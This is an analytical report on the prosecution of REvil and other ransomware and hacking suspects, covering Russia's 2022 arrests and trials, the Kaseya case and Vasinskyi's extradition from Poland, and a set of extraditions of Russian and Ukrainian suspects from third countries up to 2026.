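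Even Puzyrevsky's six-year sentence is less than half the 13 years and seven months that an American court gave the REvil affiliate Yaroslav Vasinskyi, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. The gap reflects the choice of charges as well as any leniency, because the American court was punishing more than 2,500 ransomware attacks while the Russian courts were punishing card fraud. Several years in a Russian detention centre is still a real punishment, and much more than most Russian ransomware suspects have faced at home.

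### A bargaining move

When the FSB announced the arrests, about 100,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine's border and talks with Washington were going badly. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy". According to KrebsOnSecurity, he read them as a signal that Russia would keep helping with ransomware if the United States did not impose severe sanctions over an invasion. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) reports that some observers thought Russia could have made the arrests months earlier.

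Russia also gave up little by making the arrests, because REvil was already offline. The choice of men fits this reading too. In November 2021 the United States had publicly charged a Russian, Yevgeniy Polyanin, with REvil attacks. He was the obvious person to arrest if Moscow wanted to show that it took American charges seriously. He was not among the eight defendants, and the United States still wanted him in June 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

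The American official who briefed reporters on the day of the raids said the administration saw no connection with Ukraine. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the official declined to speak for the Kremlin's motives and was crediting the arrests to Biden's diplomacy, which would have looked less impressive if Putin had been using them to get something in return.

It is harder for the theory to explain why Russia continued the prosecutions after invading Ukraine, when it had nothing left to bargain for and the men's lawyers had offered it a patriotic excuse to release them. Dissent, who had been in touch with two REvil members, expected Russia to drop the case and could not see what it gained by continuing. SecurityWeek's *Four REvil Ransomware Group Members Sentenced to Prison in Russia* also expressed surprise that the government didn't use the men's skills. Bureaucratic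 inertia could be the reason. Once the FSB had announced on television that it had destroyed a famous gang, an official who released the suspects would have had to explain why. The timing of the raids is therefore better evidence of their motive than the trials are.

### A real channel that the war closed

Shakirov attributes the raids to the working group, and the timing supports this view. The two sides had been meeting since the summer and using the legal-assistance treaty since the autumn, well before the confrontation over Ukraine reached its height. American officials confirmed that they had shared information about specific people. Megan Stifel, a co-chair of the Ransomware Task Force, an international group of experts from government and industry, told SC Media she had been optimistic about the relationship until the war.

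On this view, the weak charges are to be expected. Only six weeks passed between the raids and the invasion, hardly enough time to collect and translate evidence from Kaseya's customers. Shakirov told CyberScoop that police would naturally need more from foreign investigators or victims when no Russian organisation had been attacked, though he accepted that Russia's complaints might look like an excuse. Prosecutors in many countries also begin with whatever charge will keep a suspect in custody and add the serious ones later.

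It is unclear how much evidence the Americans withheld. Nearly all the complaints come from Russian officials and defence lawyers, and the U.S. Department of Justice declined to comment. The complaints are believable because American prosecutors are reluctant to share their files with Russia, and few U.S. officials would have wanted to help the FSB after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

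The missing evidence explains only part of the outcome. Russian prosecutors could not easily prove that these men had extorted money from JBS without hearing from JBS. But they could have charged them with creating or using REvil's encryption program, a charge that does not require a foreign victim and that they later brought against Matveev over other ransomware. They had the suspects' computers. Either the computers held no ransomware, in which case the FSB may not have caught the people who wrote it, or investigators found some and left it out of the case. Later events give the first possibility some support. New samples of REvil's malware appeared in spring 2022, and by that summer security experts thought the group had restarted on a smaller scale, even though the FSB had claimed to have identified every member.

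### A fraud case with an American label

The charges suggest a less flattering explanation, that the FSB took a gang of card thieves and presented it to Washington as REvil. The suspects were charged under Article 187 from the first day, when the channel with Washington was still open and nobody had complained about missing evidence. *Four REvil Hackers Freed After Time Served in Russian Custody* (Stahie, 2025) quotes a TASS report that the prosecutor at the second trial said Puzyrevsky had founded the group no later than October 2015. REvil did not appear until 2019, so the group that the courts convicted was at least three years older than the one the FSB said it had destroyed. Members of the convicted group denied any link between the two.

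The card thieves may still have moved into ransomware, as many criminals did when it became more profitable. The 20 luxury cars are some evidence that they did, because two thefts of unknown size would probably not have paid for them, although six years of card fraud might have. If the American official's remark about Colonial Pipeline was accurate, at least one of the arrested men was a serious ransomware attacker. The official did not name him, and no Russian charge mentions the pipeline.

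The theory also does not easily explain why the FSB acted. The known victims were cardholders in the United States, and Russian police do not usually raid 25 addresses on behalf of Americans. Without the American request, there would probably have been no case, or at least a smaller and less public one.

The most likely account combines parts of all three. American information, or the wish to be seen acting on it, led to the raids. The Kremlin probably timed them with Ukraine in mind, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. The FSB then charged the men with what it could prove on its own, and after the invasion neither government had a reason to help build a ransomware case. The identity of the defendants is the least certain part of this account, because the United States has not said publicly which of the eight men it had told Russia about.

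### The end of the cooperation

The governments largely agree on how the cooperation ended. Khramov said in April 2022 that Washington had shut the channel unilaterally, after Russia had proposed joint measures to protect critical infrastructure, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. A spokesperson for the US National Security Council confirmed that the group had not met since the war began. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, thought Russia no longer saw any benefit in the minimal cooperation it had offered. He told SC Media that he had expected little because gangs that attack foreigners and leave Russian targets alone are useful to Moscow, since they irritate Western governments and provide cover for state attacks that look like ransomware.

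Russian officials still cite the case as a success. According to Interfax (2025), Khramov said in December 2025 that the working group had eliminated REvil and that cooperation could resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it. That treaty would not oblige Russia to bring charges or hand over a citizen.

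## The arrest in Poland over the Kaseya attack

In October 2021, three months before the FSB raided the REvil suspects, Polish authorities arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian affiliate of the group, at the request of the United States. Because he was in Poland, the United States did not need Russia's help to get him. A month later, it announced charges against him and, on the same day, against a Russian affiliate, Yevgeniy Polyanin. Vasinskyi went to prison in the United States, while Polyanin lost several million dollars but is apparently still free in Russia.

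### One supplier and 1,500 victims

Kaseya, a software company in Miami, sells a tool that lets IT contractors manage their customers' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, at the start of the Independence Day weekend, hackers exploited a flaw in Kaseya's servers and used the tool to install REvil's ransomware on those customers' computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hacker Alleges Russian Government Role in Kaseya Cyber-Attack* reports that the attack affected more than 1,500 companies in 17 countries. Janofsky's *Man charged with Kaseya hack extradited to the US* mentions disruption at supermarket chains in Sweden and kindergartens in New Zealand. REvil demanded $70 million for the decryption tool.

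Kaseya called the FBI almost immediately. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said at a press conference that November that this prompt call had helped investigators trace the attack to Vasinskyi (Rev, *DOJ Charges 2 Men in Ransomware Attacks Press Conference Transcript*, 2021). The FBI also obtained a key that could unlock the victims' files. A reporter suggested to FBI Director Christopher Wray that American agencies had withheld the key for a while because they were planning an operation against REvil, and that REvil had then gone offline on its own. Wray would not confirm that sequence of events, but said that several agencies made such decisions together and that testing a key took time.

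Vasinskyi had left plenty of traces online. Krebs on Security (2021) matched two nicknames in the indictment to accounts on crime forums from 2013. It then linked the email address behind those accounts to a profile in Vasinskyi's own name on VKontakte, a Russian social network. The profile listed the FBI's tip line as his phone number. Krebs started from the indictment, so this doesn't prove that Vasinskyi was easy to find beforehand, but American prosecutors had a name within six weeks of the attack.

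### From indictment to sentence

Prosecutors in Texas obtained an indictment on 11 August 2021, and the court kept it secret. On 8 October the Polish authorities detained Vasinskyi on a provisional arrest warrant when he arrived from Ukraine at the border crossing in Dorohusk, a village in eastern Poland. That date appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* and in Polish court papers quoted in CyberScoop's *US seeks extradition of alleged Ukrainian scammer arrested at Polish border stop*, but Janofsky puts the arrest in September.

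Vasinskyi told Polish prosecutors that he had done nothing wrong. His extradition took less than five months, though a lawyer close to the case had told CyberScoop it "could take forever". American officers brought him to Dallas on 3 March 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Ransomware Defendant Extradited to United States and Arraigned in Texas*, and he appeared in court the following week.

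He pleaded guilty later that year to all 11 counts of the indictment, according to CRN's *Accused Kaseya Ransomware Attacker Sentenced To 13-Plus Years*. On 1 May 2024 the court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison, out of a maximum of 115 years, and ordered him to pay more than $16 million in restitution. The sentence covered all his REvil attacks, not only Kaseya, and the U.S. Department of Justice put the total ransom demands at more than $700 million.

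Vasinskyi has since given a different account to Jon DiMaggio, a researcher at the security company Analyst1. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he says that he prepared the Kaseya attack from the first break-in to the final test, but that others launched it, and that blackmailers probably linked to the Kremlin forced him to take part. DiMaggio caught him in no lies on the points he tested, and thought he had no reason to lie. That seems too generous, because a prisoner with years left to serve has an obvious reason to say he was forced, and Vasinskyi's defence used none of the evidence he now describes.

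### Why Poland and not Ukraine

Ukraine could not legally have extradited Vasinskyi. Under Article 25 of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine's *Constitution of Ukraine* (1996), a citizen may not be "expelled beyond the borders of Ukraine or surrendered to another State". Like the Russian ban, this one has no exceptions. The code of criminal procedure repeats the ban, according to the Council of Europe's *Ukraine* (2025), a summary of the country's extradition rules.

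Ukraine does extradite foreigners. *Hacker Extradited from Ukraine Pleads Guilty to Ryuk Ransomware Charge* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an Armenian admitted his part in the Ryuk ransomware operation after Ukraine sent him to the United States. Vasinskyi was therefore protected at home because he was a Ukrainian citizen, not because Ukraine was generally reluctant to help American prosecutors.

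Vasinskyi lost that protection when he left Ukraine, although Article 25 also promises "care and protection" to Ukrainians abroad. Poland has an extradition treaty with the United States, and he was not a Polish citizen. Ukraine's government doesn't seem to have minded the arrest, since its police and prosecutors helped with searches and interviews that investigators carried out in several countries at the time. The U.S. Department of Justice said the searches and interviews would have been impossible without their help.

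It is less clear why he crossed. When a reporter asked, Wray declined to give the reason and added, "but boy, are we glad he did." Vasinskyi may have been lured, but he may also have just been going home. Five days before the arrest, his VKontakte profile gave his city as Lublin, in eastern Poland, according to Krebs on Security. He told DiMaggio that he had worked from Poland with a few trips to Ukraine, and that he had left Poland for Ukraine on the day of the Kaseya attack. The profile could have been out of date and Vasinskyi could have misremembered, but the two sources agree. If both are right, the Americans didn't have to trick him into travelling, only to avoid giving him a reason to stay in Ukraine.

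### What the secrecy achieved

A sealed indictment is useful against a suspect like Vasinskyi, who was out of reach at first but had some reason to travel. The charge and the arrest warrant are legally complete, so prosecutors can ask a foreign government to act as soon as the suspect appears. If the Justice Department had announced the charges in August 2021, Vasinskyi could have read about them in Ukraine and stayed there.

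We can only guess whether he would have done so. He listed the FBI's tip line as his phone number, so he may not have been very cautious. But a public charge would have allowed him or a lawyer to work out that he was safe in Ukraine but not in Poland, and keeping it secret for two months had little downside for the prosecutors.

Keeping a charge sealed for long has drawbacks. The government can't put a suspect's face on a wanted poster or impose sanctions on him by name without telling him that it knows who he is. Victims don't learn that there is a case. And if the suspect never travels, the sealed charge achieves nothing. In this case, the United States announced both indictments on 8 November 2021, along with sanctions on both men and rewards of up to $10 million for information on REvil's leaders and up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of its affiliates.

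Foreign officials who are told the secret also have to keep it. On 2 November, CyberScoop broke the news of Vasinskyi's arrest, using Polish court documents, while the charges were still sealed in Texas. By then he was in custody and the searches had taken place. A similar leak in September might have warned him in time to avoid arrest.

Keeping Polyanin's indictment secret probably protected the money in his account at a cryptocurrency exchange. CyberScoop dates the indictment to August 2021 as well. If he had known about it, he could have emptied the account in a few minutes. Once the Americans had seized the account, he was bound to notice, so there was little point in hiding the charges any longer.

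### The man who stayed in Russia

Polyanin, who was 28 when the charges became public, is a good comparison because his case was so similar to Vasinskyi's. Both were alleged REvil affiliates, charged with the same types of crime by the same federal prosecutors' office in Texas, and both allegedly attacked a company that served many others. American officials believe that in August 2019 Polyanin broke into TSM Consulting, a Texas firm that manages computers for other organisations, and used its access to infect at least 20 local government agencies, according to The Record's *US arrests and charges Ukrainian man for Kaseya ransomware attack*. Attorney General Merrick Garland attributed about 3,000 attacks and $13 million in ransom payments to him. He faced up to 145 years in prison, 30 more than Vasinskyi.

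Krebs on Security traced one of his nicknames from a forum account opened in 2008 to a VKontakte profile in his real name, in the Siberian city of Barnaul. The FBI's wanted notice, as quoted by TASS, also says he is probably in Russia and possibly in Barnaul. So a failure to identify him can't explain the difference in outcome.

The United States did seize $6.1 million that Polyanin kept at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) describes as based in the Bahamas. A warrant from a Texas court was enough to take the money, and the forfeiture became final in 2023. The sum was nearly half of what he had allegedly extorted. Russia's ban on extraditing its citizens does not protect the accounts they hold with foreign companies. The Americans would have found the cryptocurrency much harder to seize if Polyanin had kept it in a wallet that only he could open,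 on a computer in Barnaul.

Three weeks after the announcement, the Daily Mail claimed to have found him there, living in a $380,000 house and driving a $74,000 Toyota. Dissent (2021), in *Daily Mail claims to have located REvil threat actor wanted by FBI*, repeated the story but warned that the newspaper was not a usual source for such news. His absence from the Russian REvil trials is at least consistent with the claim that he was living openly. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned and wanted people, still listed him as wanted in late 2024, with a street address in Barnaul, and the United States was still looking for him in June 2025. There is no sign that he has been arrested since.

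### What the border changed

The two cases fit the rule that a ban on extraditing citizens doesn't protect a suspect who is arrested in a third country. Vasinskyi entered a country that was willing to arrest him. Polyanin apparently did not, and American prosecutors could seize only the money he kept abroad.

Vasinskyi might not be free today even if he had stayed in Ukraine, which, unlike Russia, was cooperating with the investigation. The Cooperation and Judicial Assistance Database's *Refusal of ICC request* quotes what appears to be an older version of Ukraine's code of criminal procedure. It required the Prosecutor General's Office to have a case investigated at a foreign state's request when citizenship had prevented extradition, so Ukrainian prosecutors might well have tried him themselves. But Vasinskyi claims that one of the people who blackmailed him had connections in Ukrainian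 law enforcement, and four and a half months after his arrest, Russia's full-scale invasion gave Ukrainian prosecutors more urgent work. He was prosecuted in Texas because he crossed the border, but it is hard to say whether he would have avoided prison by staying in Ukraine.

The two cases also don't separate the effect of a suspect's nationality from that of his location. Polyanin was Russian and lived in Russia, and either fact might explain why he escaped arrest. At the same press conference, Monaco mentioned a Russian suspect whom the Americans had recently brought from South Korea, which suggests that location matters more. Polyanin may even have travelled since 2021. A holiday in a country that ignores American requests would not have led to his arrest, and outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

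We also can't judge from these two cases how often waiting for a suspect to travel works, because prosecutors chose to announce them together when they had an arrest and a seizure to show. They don't issue press releases about suspects under sealed indictment who crossed a border unnoticed, or about those who have stayed at home for years. Garland said Vasinskyi's arrest demonstrated how quickly the United States would catch cybercriminals "no matter where they are located". A minute or two later, he announced the charges against Polyanin, who was in Russia and still seems to be there five years later.

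## Other hacking suspects arrested abroad, 2021 to 2026

Vasinskyi came from Ukraine, which was helping the Americans, so his arrest shows little about what happens when a suspect leaves Russia. Between late 2021 and 2026, police in nine other countries detained at least ten more people whom the United States wanted for hacking or for handling hackers' money. Some had been living in Russia and were arrested on short trips abroad. Others lived in countries such as Spain and Ireland, where they had no refuge from arrest.

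### Aleksei Volkov in Rome

Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, was an initial access broker who broke into companies' networks and sold the access to other criminals. His customers, including the ransomware group Yanluowang, then encrypted the victims' data and demanded payment, sometimes tens of millions of dollars. Volkov received a share of any ransom paid. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* attributes dozens of attacks in the United States to the access he sold, with actual losses of more than $9 million and intended losses of more than $24 million.

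Prosecutors in Indiana and Pennsylvania each obtained an indictment against him. Italian police then arrested him in Rome, and Italy extradited him. In November 2025 he pleaded guilty to six counts from the two indictments, including aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, and agreed to pay his known victims at least $9.2 million. In March 2026 a court in Indiana sentenced him to 81 months in prison. That is about half of Vasinskyi's sentence, but nine months more than the longest term a Russian court gave any of the REvil defendants.

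The department did not explain in its announcement why Volkov was in Rome. Prosecutors say he lived in St Petersburg, so he was probably visiting. If so, his is the clearest case of a ransomware suspect losing a safe haven's protection by travelling. There is no sign that Russia ever prosecuted him. Because he pleaded guilty, the facts are better established than in most of the other cases, where prosecutors have yet to prove their allegations.

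### Denis Obrezko in Phuket

The case against Denis Obrezko concerns espionage rather than ransomware, but this section covers it in detail because he was certainly a visitor in the country that arrested him and an FBI affidavit explains how investigators identified him.

In September 2024 Dutch security specialists discovered that someone had used stolen browser data to get into a police employee's email account. The intruder could read the address book, which may have held the details of all 64,000 people who work for the Dutch police. Dutch intelligence named the group responsible Laundry Bear, while Microsoft calls it Void Blizzard. The FBI's account of the group appears in KosovaPress' *Një haker i dyshuar i FSB-së ruse që udhëtoi në Tajlandë*, an Albanian version of an article by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. The FBI says that, on the Russian government's orders, employees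 of the Russian company Yutek-NN stole emails from government agencies in NATO countries and from organisations that support Ukraine. Obrezko joined the company in 2023 and was its deputy director. He had worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017, though his role there is unclear.

The FBI learned of the attacks in mid-2024 from an American company, believed to be Microsoft. The hackers had used fake email addresses, which investigators traced to a second set of addresses and then to cryptocurrency payments made in 2024 and 2025. One payment led to an internet provider in Samara, Obrezko's home region. The email address behind the payments was connected to a Google account in his real name. He had used that account to register on X, Instagram and PayPal, and the PayPal account had his mobile number and date of birth.

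Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future told RFE/RL that Obrezko had made no single catastrophic mistake. Obrezko had reused a username and a Russian phone number, and the FBI gradually connected a series of small lapses. Leslie said that hackers who are good at staying hidden inside a victim's network may be much worse at hiding their identities from investigators who have a year or two to look.

On 27 May 2025 the Dutch government and Microsoft published reports on the group, neither of which named a person or company. According to the FBI, Obrezko emailed a contact known as "Ethan Hunt" a few hours after Microsoft's report appeared to arrange a meeting that same day, so he had probably read that his group had been discovered. He still travelled to Thailand, arriving on 31 October. Thai police arrested him on an American warrant in his Phuket hotel room on 6 November and seized his laptop,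 phone and a digital wallet.

Bart van den Berg, who worked at the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre when the police were hacked, thought Obrezko had either underestimated Western intelligence or overestimated how well the Russian state would protect him. A simpler explanation is that the reports named nobody, so Obrezko assumed nobody had identified him. The FBI did not publish its affidavit until he was on his way to the United States, so, like Vasinskyi, he had no particular reason to stay at home.

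Thailand extradited Obrezko in June 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *Suspected Russian hacker from 'Void Blizzard' group charged in US* reported his initial appearance in court. In early July a grand jury indicted him for conspiring to commit computer fraud and abuse. He pleaded not guilty on 9 July in a short video hearing before a judge in Boston and faces up to ten years in prison, according to Raymond (2026), in *Russian man pleads not guilty in US cyber espionage case*. His lawyer says he will contest both the law and the facts. He may have grounds to do so, since the evidence in the affidavit connects Obrezko to payments and accounts, and prosecutors still have to prove that he knowingly joined in the hacking. He had not been convicted by September, when news reports still described him as accused.

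### A tourist in Yerevan

Armenian authorities detained Aleksandr Yuryevich Ermakov at Yerevan airport on 28 June 2026 at the request of the United States. He had gone to Armenia on holiday with his wife. He was born in Omsk, lives in Moscow and used to work for the Russian prison service, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянину Ермакову могут продлить арест в Армении на 60 дней* (2026). The American case concerns REvil attacks on more than 1,000 organisations, including schools and hospitals.

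His lawyers say that the United States wants a different man, Aleksandr Gennadievich Ermakov, who is under sanctions over the Medibank theft. That would make sense, because nothing public connects the tourist with hacking, while the American government believed that the Medibank hackers had links to REvil, as KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported when the United States imposed the sanctions. According to SC Media, the lawyers say that neither the American charging papers nor the Interpol notice includes a patronymic, the middle name, formed from the father's first name, that Russians use to tell namesakes apart. They suspect that an automated system matched the two names and that nobody checked the result properly.

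The story is plausible, but it comes entirely from the man's lawyers and relatives. Red notices normally give a date of birth and often a photograph, and either should have settled within hours whether the police had the right man. Perhaps this notice had neither, or perhaps Armenian officials preferred to leave the matter to the formal procedure, in which the requesting country has to show that he is the person it wants.

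The lawyers reportedly say that the other Ermakov is serving a sentence in Russia. That sentence was reportedly probation, not prison, so it doesn't prove that he could not have been at Yerevan airport, though its terms may well have kept him in Russia.

On 20 July the Armenian justice ministry said it was considering the extradition, according to the news site PanARMENIAN.Net. The next day the suspect's brother told RIA Novosti that the detention might be extended by 60 days. The newspaper Vechernyaya Moskva reported that the suspect's health had suffered in custody and that the Russian foreign ministry had taken an interest in the case. There seems to be no public report since then of his release or transfer to the United States.

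If the lawyers are right, a man with no connection to ransomware spent at least three weeks in a cell because of his name. The mistake would also have hurt the investigation. A. G. Ermakov already knew from the sanctions that Western governments were after him, but he may not have known that American prosecutors had charged him over REvil until the Russian press reported it after his namesake's arrest.

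The case is evidence that travel exposes Russian hackers to arrest only if the lawyers are wrong. Either way, it shows that Armenia, which has close economic ties to Russia, was willing to hold a Russian citizen for the United States.

### Eight suspects whom other countries handed over

The table lists eight suspects, including Obrezko, whom foreign governments transferred to the United States. Three of the cases do not involve ransomware.

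| Suspect | Nationality | Usual residence | Place of arrest | Months from arrest to transfer | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denis Dubnikov | Russian | Unclear, probably Russia | Netherlands | About 9 | Laundering ransoms for Ryuk | Pleaded guilty in 2023 |
| Rostislav Panev | Russian and Israeli | Israel | Israel | 7 | LockBit developer | In custody awaiting trial in March 2025 |
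| Artem Stryzhak | Ukrainian | Spain | Spain | 10 | Nefilim affiliate | Pleaded guilty in December 2025 |
| Oleksii Lytvynenko | Ukrainian | Ireland | Ireland | 27 | Conti member | First US court appearance in October 2025 |
| Roman Khlynovskiy | Kazakh | Unclear | Italy | Unknown | Extortion with the INC and Lynx groups | First US court appearance in November 2026 |
| Denis Obrezko | Russian | Russia | Thailand | 7 | **Not ransomware:** espionage | Pleaded not guilty in July 2026 |
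| Searzhudin Aktulaev | Russian | Unclear | Cyprus | 15 | **Not ransomware:** data-stealing malware | First US court appearance in August 2026 |
| Sergei Filimonov | Russian | Unclear | Georgia | Unknown | **Not ransomware:** bank fraud | Pleaded not guilty in September 2026 |

SecurityWeek's *Russian Man Extradited to US for Laundering Ryuk Ransomware Money* reports that American prosecutors accused Dubnikov and others of laundering at least $70 million for the people behind Ryuk. He allegedly handled more than $400,000 of it in a single month. The table includes him because ransomware groups depend on people who can turn cryptocurrency into usable cash, and because that work may require more contact with foreign banks and customers than writing software does.

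Panev's arrest gave investigators his computer and a chance to question him, which they don't get by indicting a suspect who stays in Russia. On the computer they found an administrator's login for an online repository of LockBit's source code, along with access to the control panel that affiliates used. Panev told Israeli investigators that he had written code to disable antivirus programs and to print the ransom note on every printer in a victim's network, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

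When Nefilim's administrators gave Stryzhak access to their software in June 2021, in return for 20 percent of his takings, he asked whether he should pick a new username in case the FBI broke into the group's control panel. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Spain to Face Conspiracy to Use Ransomware Charge* gives his home as Barcelona. He apparently did not worry about living there, although Spain has an extradition treaty with the United States.

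Lytvynenko lived in Cork. Prosecutors say he controlled data stolen from many of Conti's victims and kept committing cybercrimes until a few days before Irish police arrested him in July 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Ireland in Connection with Conti Ransomware*. An Irish court kept him in custody during the extradition proceedings, which took 27 months, while Vasinskyi's extradition from Poland took less than five. Extradition can therefore be slow even from a cooperative country, and a suspect who fights it may spend longer in a foreign jail than some courts would have sentenced him to for the crime.

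Khlynovskiy's case is the most recent. Prosecutors allege that he belonged to the "8-Digits Team", which worked with two ransomware groups and boasted of holding more than 70 million confidential health records. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026), FBI Director Kash Patel says the campaign's ransom demands came to more than $500 million. Khlynovskiy faces five charges and up to 27 years in prison, according to Otto's *Alleged ransomware group member extradited from Italy to face US charges* (2026). One charge is for threatening to publish intimate images, under a law that Congress passed in 2025.

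Aktulaev and others allegedly used about 255 fake accounts on a website for freelance workers to send infected Excel files to some 80,000 people in 2016 and 2017 (Mascellino, 2026, *Russian Man Extradited Over Malware Campaign Targeting Freelancers*). Cyprus arrested him more than seven years later, in May 2025. Filimonov, a web developer, is accused of helping to steal bank customers' passwords through fake login pages that the group advertised on search engines. The FBI had confirmed losses of about $14.6 million by December 2025, and Georgian and Estonian police helped to catch him (Warminsky, 2026, *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US*).

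### Travellers and residents

Police arrested Stryzhak, Lytvynenko and Panev at home in Spain, Ireland and Israel. Their arrests confirm that these countries extradite ransomware suspects. They don't show that travel is dangerous for a hacker who lives in Russia, because none of the three seems to have been relying on Russian protection at the time. American officials tend to treat all these cases alike. When Spain handed over Stryzhak, the federal prosecutor in Brooklyn said that foreign hackers who believed American justice could not reach them were wrong, but Stryzhak had an address in Barcelona and never had much reason to believe that.

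Obrezko is the only suspect in the table who certainly left a safe haven for a trip. He arrived in Thailand less than a week before his arrest and was staying in a hotel. Volkov probably made a similar trip to Italy, and Dubnikov may have made one to the Netherlands. It is unclear from the public record where Khlynovskiy, Aktulaev and Filimonov were living. A Russian in Georgia or Cyprus could easily be a resident, since many Russians moved to both countries after the invasion of Ukraine. A suspect who emigrates gives up Russia's protection permanently, not just for the length of a trip.

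The evidence that people living in Russia can lose its protection by traveling abroad comes from only two or three people, fewer than the number of press releases suggests. Only one of them, Volkov, took part in ransomware attacks. These cases show that such arrests can happen, but there are too few to estimate how often they do.

The United States had no extradition treaty with Georgia or Armenia as of a 2016 Congressional Research Service list. Georgia handed over Filimonov anyway, and Armenia was at least willing to consider extraditing Ermakov, so Russian hackers may risk extradition even from countries that aren't on the list. Both countries have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which members can use as a legal basis for extradition if they have no treaty with each other. It isn't clear whether Georgia relied on it.

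Thailand's decision also matters because of who Obrezko allegedly worked for. A government might extradite a common criminal more readily than a man accused of hacking on the orders of a major power it must deal with afterwards. Thailand took seven months, as long as Israel took to extradite Panev. Obrezko's years at the FSB evidently did not prevent his extradition, though outsiders do not know how hard Moscow tried to stop it.

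### What the announcements leave out

Most of these cases became public because the Department of Justice announced them, usually when the suspect first appeared in an American court. Like the announcement of Vasinskyi's arrest, these announcements don't cover suspects who crossed a border unnoticed. Prosecutors also have little reason to publicise an arrest that ended with a foreign judge refusing extradition. The Ermakov case, an exception, became widely known because his family and lawyers talked to the press.

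The record therefore includes arrests but omits nearly all the trips on which suspects avoided arrest. Readers can't tell from the announcements whether police catch a suspect on one trip in two or one in two hundred.

A small risk on each trip could still be serious over a career. Suppose, for illustration, that a wanted hacker has a one in twenty chance of arrest each time he goes abroad. Over ten trips, his chance of being arrested at some point would be about 40 percent. Aktulaev's case shows why the long run matters, since he had to face the charges more than seven years after the alleged crimes. Hackers who tell each other that a friend went to Turkey and came back safely may therefore underestimate the risk.

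The chances of arrest are hard to judge because there seems to be no official count of how many people American prosecutors have charged with ransomware crimes or how many remain free. Sealed indictments would make any public count incomplete. Partial figures exist for two groups. By March 2025 federal prosecutors in New Jersey had charged seven LockBit members, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Three were in custody, and the other four, including Khoroshev and Matveev, were out of American reach. In Tennessee, prosecutors had charged four alleged Conti members besides Lytvynenko by September 2023, and the announcement of his extradition two years later mentioned no arrest among them. If those four were still free, the Americans had caught four of the twelve people charged in these two sets of cases.

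The rate of one in three probably overstates the danger of travelling. It includes Panev and Lytvynenko, who lived in cooperative countries, and leaves out people whom investigators never identified. It also covers two of the most famous groups, which police in many countries spent years investigating.

Officials publish totals for arrests and convictions, but these don't show how many hacking suspects were arrested abroad. Patel said in November 2026 that the FBI had obtained 157 extraditions over 21 months, up 121 percent, and 84 "foreign transfers of custody", up 71 percent. These figures cover fugitives of every kind, and Patel did not say how many were hackers or how many came from countries that refuse extradition. By October 2025, the Department of Justice's computer crime section had convicted more than 180 cybercriminals since 2020. Otto reports a figure of more than 220 by November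 2026, though that total also includes people convicted of intellectual property crimes. Many of those convicted may never have been outside the United States.

### Whether suspects travel less than before

In July 2026, Eckel wrote in RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* that it is now "relatively rare" for Russian hackers to be detained abroad. Until 2021, according to the version in KosovaPress, police around the world regularly arrested Russians on American warrants, and Moscow complained that the United States was hunting its citizens. Czech police, for example, arrested Yevgeny Nikulin in October 2016 as soon as he entered the country. An American court sentenced him to seven years for hacking LinkedIn, and he was back in Russia by 2023.

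But two months later, The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) that Thailand, Cyprus and Georgia had extradited three Russians accused of cybercrime to the United States since June. The newspaper linked the extraditions to a growing American effort to prosecute hackers abroad.

One report is about arrests and the other about extraditions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Cyprus arrested Aktulaev in May 2025, and Thailand arrested Obrezko that November. The date of Filimonov's arrest is not public, but prosecutors say his scheme ran until October 2025 and a grand jury indicted him the following month, so the arrest probably came after that. The three arrests were spread over a year or so, but the extraditions all came within three months because the foreign proceedings happened to finish at about the same time. One of the three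 cases is also the one RFE/RL considered unusual.

RFE/RL gives no figures for either period, so its claim rests on a reporter's knowledge of the subject. The claim is probably right, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that Russian hackers have learned not to travel abroad.

The decline, if there was one, began when Russians in general were travelling less to the countries most likely to arrest hacking suspects. The pandemic closed borders in 2020 and 2021. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, direct flights between Russia and the European Union stopped and EU countries became much more reluctant to issue visas to Russians. A hacker who used to spend his summers in Spain might now go to Turkey or Thailand for the same reasons as other Russians. The places of arrest fit this explanation, though there are too few cases to show much. Before 2022 they included the Czech Republic,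 Switzerland and the Netherlands, whereas Obrezko and the tourist Ermakov were detained in popular destinations that Russians could still visit easily.

American priorities may have changed too. Since 2022, investigators who work on Russian hacking have also had to deal with the war in Ukraine, and police have put a lot of effort into seizing servers and websites, which they can do even if suspects never travel.

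Some evidence suggests that hackers know they risk arrest abroad. Matveev told other criminals in 2021 not to leave the country, and van den Berg said that people in Obrezko's position should have known they could be arrested outside Russia. A decade of well-publicised arrests has probably deterred some hackers from travelling. But Volkov apparently went to Italy while selling access to ransomware groups, and Obrezko went to Thailand after two governments had turned their attention to his group. The men who end up in court are the ones who were not deterred, so their cases don't show how many others stayed home.

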